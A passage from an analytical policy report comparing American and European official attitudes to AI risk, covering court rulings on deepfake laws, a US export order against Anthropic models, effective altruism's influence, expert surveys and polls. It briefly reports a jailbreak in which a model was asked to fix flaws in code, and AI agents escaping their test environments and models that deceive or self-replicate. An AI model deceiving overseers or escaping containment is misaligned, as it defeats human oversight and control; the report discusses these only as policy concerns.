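Courts elsewhere have also ruled against election-deepfake laws. In January 2026 a federal judge appointed by Biden permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing its law (Bloomberg Government, *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*, 2026). That September another federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a former Republican legislator and a political committee. Their planned mailers included an AI image of a Democratic legislator as a pickpocket robbing a cowboy (Lutey, *Federal Judge Blocks Montana’s AI Campaign Ad Law*, 2026). Montana's enforcement official had testified that the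 committee's earlier mailers were exempt as satire, but he had also sent a warning letter, and the judge found the threat of enforcement credible.

Some laws remain in force despite legal challenges. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court let Minnesota keep enforcing its 2023 ban on election deepfakes because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for a halt. That delay has no bearing on whether the ban is constitutional. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a judge refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to suspend a law that lets the state fine companies whose tools create nude images of real people. National Law Review's opinion piece *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) recommends Arizona's approach, which requires creators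 to disclose deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, exempts satire and fines offenders $10 a day at first.

Because of these rulings, few American rules on political disinformation survive, so the laws still in force understate how much American officials care about it. Legislators in at least five states passed laws on it, and disinformation was among the leading worries in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

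The First Amendment also explains less than American politicians sometimes suggest. The White House cited free speech when it removed the word "misinformation" from the federal AI Risk Management Framework, but the framework imposed no penalties, so removing the word was a political choice. Free speech also gives Congress no reason to let lenders use software that rejects applicants by race.

### Where the companies are

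Another explanation is that the leading developers are American, so officials in Washington regularly meet people who expect superintelligence, while officials in Brussels mostly read about them. The fullest version of this argument is *Europe 2031*, a scenario of nearly 20,000 words that a group of European AI researchers published in June 2026. It follows two fictional friends, Florence Dubois, who works on AI policy at the Commission, and Christian Voss, who runs a start-up in San Francisco. Apart from the characters' own stories, it presents events up to May 2026 as true and later events as speculation.

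Dubois visits California, where dinner guests calmly predict that artificial general intelligence is two or three years away. They impress her, but she decides that their claims would sound insane in a Commission meeting room, so she doesn't repeat them there. When she later describes how much AI is speeding up programming, a colleague asks for peer-reviewed studies. Her colleagues have little experience with such tools because they effectively can't use Claude or ChatGPT on work devices. After Anthropic declares Mythos too dangerous to release, a Commission lawyer jokes that the company has built a nuclear weapon and is now selling bomb shelters. These reactions are understandable, but they mean that the warnings reach Brussels late, second-hand and from companies it distrusts.

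These scenes are fiction by people who want Europe to build far more data centres, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Schaefer that it was unfair to portray EU policymakers as out of touch, because Commission staff understand the technology well even if they aren't engineers. Nicole Lemke of interface thought the scenario was right that Europeans can be quick to judge American ways of working.

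*Europe 2031* is mainly a warning about Europe's dependence. According to the scenario, Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the US more than 80 per cent. In the speculative part, Washington threatens to cut off computing power unless it gets control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for advanced chips. Yet one co-author wrote in Semafor that the others consider far worse outcomes possible, "up to and including human extinction". They still chose to warn Europe about dependence, perhaps because they expected that warning to be taken more seriously. They also had a substantive reason, since they argue that Europe can make AI safer worldwide only if it competes at the frontier. Schaefer notes, however, that they put this argument in the FAQ.

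### The Fable order

*Europe 2031* forecast that the US government would block Europeans from a frontier model. This happened two days after it was published, about three years earlier than forecast. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which requires a particular company to obtain export licences. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. To comply, it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

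The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. It also argued that recalling models over such narrow weaknesses, if applied as a general standard, would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

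The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Lutnick used the word for a product's fit with national interests, whereas AI researchers use it for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

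After a safety restriction cut off Europe's access overnight, the Commission responded mainly as a customer. Its spokesperson for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode further proof that Europe needed more technological independence. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment" of joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a rival to Fable and should secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. The debate was mostly about who controls the technology and much less about whether Fable was dangerous.

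The order supports the claim that dependence is a central European worry. There is much less support for the claim that being close to the developers makes officials fear extinction. Trump and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, could meet any developer they liked, and both dismissed the warnings. Von der Leyen, in Brussels, endorsed a slower pace and cited the same American chief executives whom Europeans, on this theory, don't hear. Benifei heard Stuart Russell's warnings in Brussels, and EU leaders heard Hinton's in Dublin.

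Distance may still explain suspicion, such as the charge that companies talk about catastrophe to sell their products. According to the Semafor article, though, many senior figures in AI were already worried in 2019, before there was a large industry with products to sell. This is a good answer to the charge that the fear is invented, although a sincere fear can also be useful in marketing.

### The race with China

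American officials often cite China to explain their position, as Vance did when asked whether the US could pause AI development. Such answers are based on the assumption that AI will be extremely powerful, as are calls to ban superintelligence.

People who share that belief can still reach different conclusions. If the winner of the race can control the technology, every month of delay gives a rival a chance to gain a decisive advantage. If nobody can control it, winning offers no protection, and it makes sense to slow everyone down. An official can hold some of each view, so the choice depends on how the danger of falling behind compares with the danger of losing control.

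A simple calculation shows how two officials with identical forecasts could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both believe that racing raises the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points but cuts the chance of China taking the lead by 30 points. Let *L* be how bad they consider a loss of control, and *C* how bad they consider a Chinese lead. Racing then looks better whenever

0.30 × *C* > 0.05 × *L*

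which means whenever a Chinese lead is more than one-sixth as bad as losing control. An official who rates it a quarter as bad would want speed, and one who rates it a tenth as bad would want limits. The numbers are invented and the two dangers are not really separate, since a Chinese company could lose control of its AI too. But the sum shows why someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction would find it hard to justify racing, while someone who expects a temporary accident would not.

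The US case for speed also depends on China, and would weaken if Beijing slowed down as well. Wasil and Durgin found some signs of shared concern in their 2024 collection of statements. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans or replicate themselves. The committee's list of risks also included content that "violates core Socialist values", so Beijing's idea of AI safety covers much that Washington would call censorship. Wasil and Durgin describe the scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority. Public statements alone can't show whether China would keep to an agreement.

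This explanation accounts well for divisions within the US, such as that between members of Congress who want to win the race to human-level AI and those who worry about its safety. It accounts less well for the gap between the US and Europe, because Europeans have the same argument, with the US as the rival instead of China. Kutyniok wanted Europe to invest in its own models, while Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Schaefer that Europe should not copy huge, autonomous American models because of the safety consequences.

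The Fable order shows that some part of the government was willing to slow an American company for the sake of security. It covered every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries, and for more than two weeks Americans lost access to the models too. An administration concerned only with beating China would have kept Chinese users out and let American companies sell to everyone else. Trump's agreement with Xi on a channel for AI incidents also suggests concerns beyond beating China, although the channel doesn't limit anyone's AI development.

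### What Brussels may regulate

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The AI Act therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely. The Commission also had a practical reason to use Article 114, because it feared that each country would adopt its own AI law.

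The legal basis of a law influences how officials describe a danger. Lawmakers who rely on the EU's power to regulate its internal market have to write rules for what companies sell, and they discuss those rules with the companies, consumer groups and digital ministries. Intelligence services and armed forces have less reason to take part. But Marusvić argues in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that the role of this power has shifted from merely opening up a common market to building a regulated one that protects fundamental rights.

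In the final negotiations, member states secured an exclusion from the AI Act for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, describes this as the latest stage in a long struggle between governments claiming such exemptions and the EU's Court of Justice attaching conditions to them. The act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, adds that the act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. *Recital 24*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, justifies the military exclusion partly by the same treaty article.

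The US Commerce Department oversees trade and also decides which exports threaten national security, so it could stop the sale of Fable with one letter. The AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office no comparable power to act on national security grounds.

Officials in Brussels raise security concerns even though this division of powers gives the EU little authority over security. Von der Leyen's September 2026 case for a slowdown was mainly about hacking, and Lagodinsky asked for a European AI defence shield. Von der Leyen's commitments, such as inviting the frontier labs to talks, stayed closer to the EU's powers, because the treaties restrict the Commission's actions much more than its president's speeches.

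The exclusion also covers only systems used *exclusively* for security or military purposes. A model that a company sells to the public remains within the AI Act even if a terrorist could use it to design a weapon. The EU can therefore regulate the commercial sources of catastrophic risk, and the treaties do not explain any reluctance to do so.

Legal powers do not seem to be the main reason Europeans emphasise investment and dependence on foreign technology. If they were, national governments in Europe, which control armies and intelligence services, should sound more like Washington than the Commission does. In public, however, Macron and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, have talked mostly about those two subjects. The evidence is thin, because no published survey has asked European defence ministries the questions that the Institute for Security and Technology asked American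 practitioners.

### What the 2026 reversal rules out

The simplest explanation for the US reversal is the change of president. Biden and Trump governed under the same First Amendment, with the same domestic AI industry and the same competition with China, but Biden ordered developers to share safety tests and Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. In the EU, Ursula von der Leyen remained Commission president, so a change of leader cannot explain her move from quoting a warning in 2023 to asking for a slower pace in 2026. She cited recent events, such as agents escaping their test environments and models becoming far better at hacking.

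The weakest explanation is that proximity to Silicon Valley produces fear of extinction, since some of the officials closest to the companies were among the most dismissive of the risk. The explanation based on legal tradition also goes too far if it means that Europeans can see only discrimination and disinformation as risks. It better explains which laws last, as the American deepfake rulings show. The division of EU powers helps explain the form of European policy but not the fears behind it.

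The China argument persists partly because it is compatible with almost any policy. Nobody can predict an official's vote from it without knowing how bad the official thinks a Chinese lead would be and whether they expect Beijing to slow down.

Europe's dependence on American AI explains the most. It accounts for the Commission's response to the Fable order and for the MEPs who wanted access to Mythos. It also fits von der Leyen's appeals in September for the leading developers to slow down and in November for Europe to "speed up". But dependence would not by itself have led her to cite escaped agents or compare AI models with medicines. By then she was also worried about the dangers of AI itself, a concern that the Americans closest to the technology had helped to give her.

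## Advisers, campaigners and public opinion

Developers and researchers helped to make von der Leyen worry about AI. Lobbyists, campaigners, contractors and junior staff paid by outside organisations also brief officials, and they disagree about which dangers matter. In both Washington and Brussels, critics have accused the effective altruism network of having too much influence.

### Effective altruism in Washington

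Effective altruism is a loose movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Early members focused on cheap ways of saving lives, such as mosquito nets. Its main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophes, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Some members are "longtermists", who believe that protecting future generations should be a top priority, as Scribner (2026) explains in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing, so longtermists can rank even a small chance of it above problems that hurt millions of people now.

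The movement's largest funder of work on AI has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Lazzaro 2023, in Fortune). Open Philanthropy also gave $2.9 million to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and places them for one or two years in offices such as those of senators and the Department of Defense. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes its purpose as closing the gap between policymaking and new technology.

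A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, appeared around the end of 2023. By then, Open Philanthropy was funding staff in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked to look into AI. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had played a crucial part in drafting Biden's executive order.

The newcomers annoyed many people who already worked on technology policy. Washington's regulators were used to practical disputes over racial profiling, copyright or jobs. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said the new arrivals were talking about "a whole different topic, in a whole different style". One biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration". Another thought that repetition was persuading lawmakers to treat existential risk as a given, and many suspected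 the funders of using the issue to distract Congress from present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticised a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers on whether chatbots could help people make bioweapons, saying anyone could find the same information with Google.

Defenders replied that the network had taken up the issue before others did. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had started building it almost ten years earlier, when existential risk from AI "wasn't on anyone's radar". Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, said that critics had also derided its work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived.

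The fellowships gave Congress some of the technical staff it lacked, paid for by the people who cared most about AI. But the funders also influence which experts arrive, and Hanson called the money for AI fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". Several critics who spoke to Politico asked for anonymity because they feared losing money from the same funders, and that fear is better evidence of the funders' power than most of what the critics said.

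The policies that followed look less like capture. Biden's order covered present harms as well as safety tests, so the network seems to have added a concern to the agenda without removing the older ones. The network also did not win over every lawmaker it reached. At a screening in November 2023, a Future of Life Institute staff member urged Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models. Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement that May, was noncommittal. He told Politico he wasn't sure AI posed threats on that scale, and wondered why so few of these groups asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

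### The movement as a political target

In 2023 the complaints came largely from people worried about bias and privacy, but two years later they came from the White House. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). After the Anthropic warnings of September 2026, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.

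That month a memo attacking the movement circulated inside the White House. A Trump political adviser who doesn't work there wrote it, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser named Dario Amodei as one of the network's builders and accused it of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to some members' interest in animal welfare.

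Amodei says he is not a member of the effective altruism movement, but Time magazine found deep ties to it among Anthropic's early staff and funders, according to Scribner. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Defense Department's post for satire. He accepts that some effective altruists put preventing extinction above everything else. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that AI now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more of the money for years.

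The memo may well make Republican officials less willing to mention extinction, because doing so now risks making them sound like followers of a movement that the president's allies mock. Campaigners have looked for ways round this. Humans First, a campaign that effective altruists helped to start, recruited more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to sign a letter in May 2026. They asked Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Some of Trump's allies suspected that the campaign was a front for wealthy donors. The signatories may still have been sincere, since Bannon has no obligation to effective altruists.

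### Who reaches the president

The people with the most direct access to Trump in 2026 were mostly on the other side of the argument. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how Sacks got Trump to scrap a planned order in May that a White House team had spent months negotiating. The order would have put AI models through an extended government review. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then persuaded Trump to sign a slimmer version.

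Something similar happened in August. Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed an industry-funded body to set AI standards, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The proposal stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk each told Trump they disliked it. They worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would control the body. That objection is reasonable, but all three men also had businesses that stood to gain from lighter rules.

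Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross often pushed for more scrutiny. They met almost daily to discuss the risks and worried mainly about weapons, out-of-control agents and cyberattacks on banks. The report draws on several officials' accounts, so it is stronger evidence of worry inside the administration than the single industry source who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. It also describes disagreements among the worried officials. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

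The test used to judge whether effective altruists buy influence should also apply to AI investors and executives. Sacks's venture capital firm holds stakes in many AI companies, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking rules. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and groups linked to him. That is more than eight times Horizon's startup funding, although Open Philanthropy's total spending in Washington ran to hundreds of millions. None of this proves that money decided anything, as Trump may have preferred the advice he was already inclined to follow.

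### The AI Office and its contractors

In Brussels the argument concerns a much smaller group, the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The unit has over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In a March 2026 MLex commentary, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many of the unit's officials have links to effective altruism and that their focus on catastrophe was gaining ground over a rival tradition centred on human rights.

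"Many" is imprecise, and a link could be anything from a past grant to one conference. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told an MEP that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The same people can have both the links and the technical backgrounds. Neither description fits the unit's first head, Matthieu Delescluse, especially well, since he came with two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

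The links have an ordinary explanation. The AI Office has struggled to recruit because of low pay, slow procedures and pressure to hire from every member state, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, recommends the office as a promising place for "helping AGI go well" on its page *European Union, AI Office*. People who believe AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to accept a badly paid job preventing it. A unit could fill up with them without anyone planning it, and might still lean towards their priorities.

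The Commission has also hired outside specialists. Late in 2025 it gave contracts for work on "loss of control" to METR, to EquiStamp, an American company that tests AI systems, and to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, according to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*. METR's head, Beth Barnes, had said on 80,000 Hours' podcast that getting AI's benefits sooner would not justify even a 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover. A further contract, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, went to a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). A researcher from the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, joined the 60-member scientific panel that advises the AI Office, as the center announced in *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

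So the Commission is paying for advice from people who openly fear catastrophe. But few organisations know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and much of their work can be checked. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that researchers working on the EU's approach start from historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, then measure how much AI adds to what an attacker could do. The EU also asks researchers to publish their methods, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. A biased evaluator would find it hard to fake such a result. Bias could enter more easily earlier, when someone decides which dangers to test for, and Bertuzzi's question is fair at that stage.

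European critics have objected to different influences. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives. Shrishak and Birhane think the Commission relies too heavily on American chief executives. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Judging by these meetings, companies had far more chances than effective altruists to influence the Commission's leaders.

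### Impressions from the meeting room

People who brief officials professionally tend to describe ignorance more than regulatory capture. One advocate, who runs a think tank and meets ministers' staff and international bodies, estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums lacked a basic awareness of the danger. In the advocate's experience, most people who staff the Commission or organise AI summits have never discussed it, and some of those who have did not believe it. Even after Anthropic announced Mythos, officials asked whether it was just hype.

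This is the impression of one advocate, who was also asking funders to pay for more briefings. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has taken over EU policy. A unit of 40 specialists can be deeply worried while the ministers, ambassadors and senior officials above them have barely considered the question.

### What scientists tell governments

When officials ask scientists directly, the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the Irish Times, records that some experts find human extinction plausible and others find it implausible. One hundred experts prepared the report with the backing of 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU. Officials who want numbers will find surveys that seem to contradict each other.

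In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) is based on 4,260 responses. Respondents were asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and answered in their own words. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in media and policy.

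For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated in late 2025 how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. For 18 of the risks, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. According to the paper, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results.

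Much of the gap comes from the questions asked. O'Donovan and colleagues asked each researcher for a single worry, so one who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but was angrier about fake news would have counted only under misinformation. The question therefore measured what researchers rank first rather than what they think is likely, a distinction this report also applies to officials.

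When the same respondents picked harms from a list, they most often chose disinformation, data use without consent and cybercrime. Yet only 8.8 per cent had written misinformation as their main worry, and 4 per cent had written privacy. People recognise many dangers on a list that they would not bring up first.

The results also depended on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the written answers. They used 51 categories, and worries about runaway AI fell into several of them. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment add up to 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use. That total overstates concern about extinction, because one answer could count in up to three categories and not everyone worried about control has extinction in mind. Other categories can be combined too. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together appeared in nearly a quarter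 of the answers.

A rating scale has the opposite bias, because the experts scored every risk separately and no risk took anything away from another. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 per cent. Few of the experts can have believed that. The risks overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the true implied figure is lower. Averages also hide disagreement. If 80 experts out of 100 said 2 per cent and the other 20 said 50 per cent, the average would be 11.6 per cent, even though four in five thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

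"Catastrophic" also covered far more than extinction. It included anything that caused at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to things like democracy or privacy. An expert could therefore give a high figure for inequality and unemployment without expecting anyone to die. The researchers acknowledge that these thresholds are not equivalent, and that the harm from an authoritarian regime nobody could remove might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

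Neither group represents scientists in general. Only 7.6 per cent of those invited to the London survey responded, it was available only in English, and 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so it is weak evidence of what staff at the leading companies think. It took place before most of the progress that frightened officials in 2026. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of the others, some of whom may since have changed their minds. O'Donovan and colleagues compared men with women and universities with companies, but not Americans with Europeans. Officials can quote one survey to argue that few researchers worry about extinction, or the other to argue for tougher rules.

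### Do officials follow voters?

Americans appear more worried about AI than Europeans, the opposite of what we would expect if officials followed public opinion. In the best recent comparison, the pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the US, Britain and seven other European countries about AI in 2026. Half of Americans said its effects on society were already negative, compared with 46 per cent of Britons and 35 per cent of continental Europeans, according to Social Europe. Between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know.

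Social Europe doesn't give the poll's fieldwork dates or sponsor. The question covered every kind of harm, so people who answered "negative" may have been thinking of fake images or a data centre next door, which some 63 per cent of Americans said would be bad news. The poll therefore can't show which public fears extinction more. But Americans, the more worried public, have no comprehensive federal AI law, while Europeans have the AI Act. The EU adopted the act two years before the poll, so Europeans may be calmer partly because they believe the problem is already being dealt with.

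American polls on policy are more detailed. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It recruited them from opt-in online panels, weighted the results to match the electorate, and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. Voters had to choose between two policies at a time.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
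|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

The ban would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe. Many people who chose it over no regulation preferred safety standards when offered them, so the 63 per cent is a poor measure of support for stopping AI. The institute's most striking results came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement: 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84 per cent that the risk of losing control is serious and Congress should make sure it is addressed. People tend to agree with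 statements pollsters read out, and few would oppose an off switch. The questions that made people choose between policies are more informative, and support was large there too.

Republicans and Democrats barely differed, with 77 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats preferring mandatory standards to no regulation. Among Trump voters, 84 per cent wanted the off switch. Three months later, Trump told the country that the only guardrail it needed was a smart president. According to Hindustan Times, he also kept defending data centres when outside advisers warned him that it made him look out of touch. Axios reported in June that White House advisers, including Sacks, had pushed Congress to override state AI laws. In the institute's poll, only 16 per cent of voters and 20 per cent of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half of voters would let states act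 until Congress passes federal rules.

Politicians can ignore majorities like these because few people base their vote on AI. Social Europe describes AI as an issue on which a party can't build a coalition but could easily lose one. The polls have the same weakness as the experts' rating scale, since a voter who wants an off switch when a pollster brings it up may never think of it when choosing a candidate. That may be changing, as 74 per cent of the institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. For now, officials seem to respond more to individuals than to polls. In June, most voters already wanted Congress to address loss of control, but dozens of members spoke up only in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and explained why.

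## Experiments on how risk is described

Critics of extinction warnings fear that they draw attention and legislation away from harms that are already happening. Campaigners who fear extinction want to know which warnings will get voters and legislators to act. Both assume that how people describe AI's dangers changes what governments do. Since 2021, researchers have run a handful of experiments that test parts of that assumption.

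### The case that extinction talk diverts attention

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the evidence directly, a tactic other industries later copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by warning that their products could wipe out civilisation. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down the risk of accidents. He says the AI warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggest that only the people who build these systems can control them.

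Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits, when von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act. He doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it.

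Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, explain why extinction is a comfortable subject for a company. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. They also describe how fear of extinction could crowd out other concerns without any plan by the companies. Longtermists often compare problems by expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the expected loss is

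0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives

If we count a trillion people who might otherwise be born, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. No case of fraud or discrimination has an expected loss that large. Loi and colleagues object that the 1 per cent comes from expert opinion, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin. They also object that the calculation leaves out dignity and rights.

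In CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), the Brussels think tank criticises how longtermists treat time. Governments usually discount future losses, so that a loss *V* that happens *t* years from now counts as

*V* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent, a loss a century away counts for about 5 per cent of the same loss today. Longtermists set the rate at zero, according to CEPS, and policymakers who followed them would have to put survival above education, work and every other goal.

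This objection is weaker against a danger that could come before 2030, as Jacob Coxon warned, than against one a century away. Over ten years, a 3 per cent discount rate removes only about a quarter of the loss. The expected loss also reaches 80 million lives without counting people not yet born. So the main disagreement is about the probability of extinction, which the choice of discount rate does little to settle.

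Critics of extinction talk disagree about whether it influenced the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it helped to weaken the act. CEPS, which was just as hostile to such talk, pointed out in January 2024 that von der Leyen's reference to extinction is not in the act. France, Germany and Italy had also pressed for lighter rules, and Macron's stated reasons were economic.

The main American example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable for harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, cites critics who think such bills steer the debate towards speculative threats. The review found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of the power of big technology companies.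 But SB 1047 does not fit easily with the idea that talk of extinction protects these companies, because the bill would have burdened them. Bareis and colleagues also write that JD Vance's ties to technology investors helped to move the existential risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

### Why concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another

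Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the diversion argument into four claims about extinction talk: that it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each claim, they asked whether the effect is real, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether the effect would take attention away from present harms.

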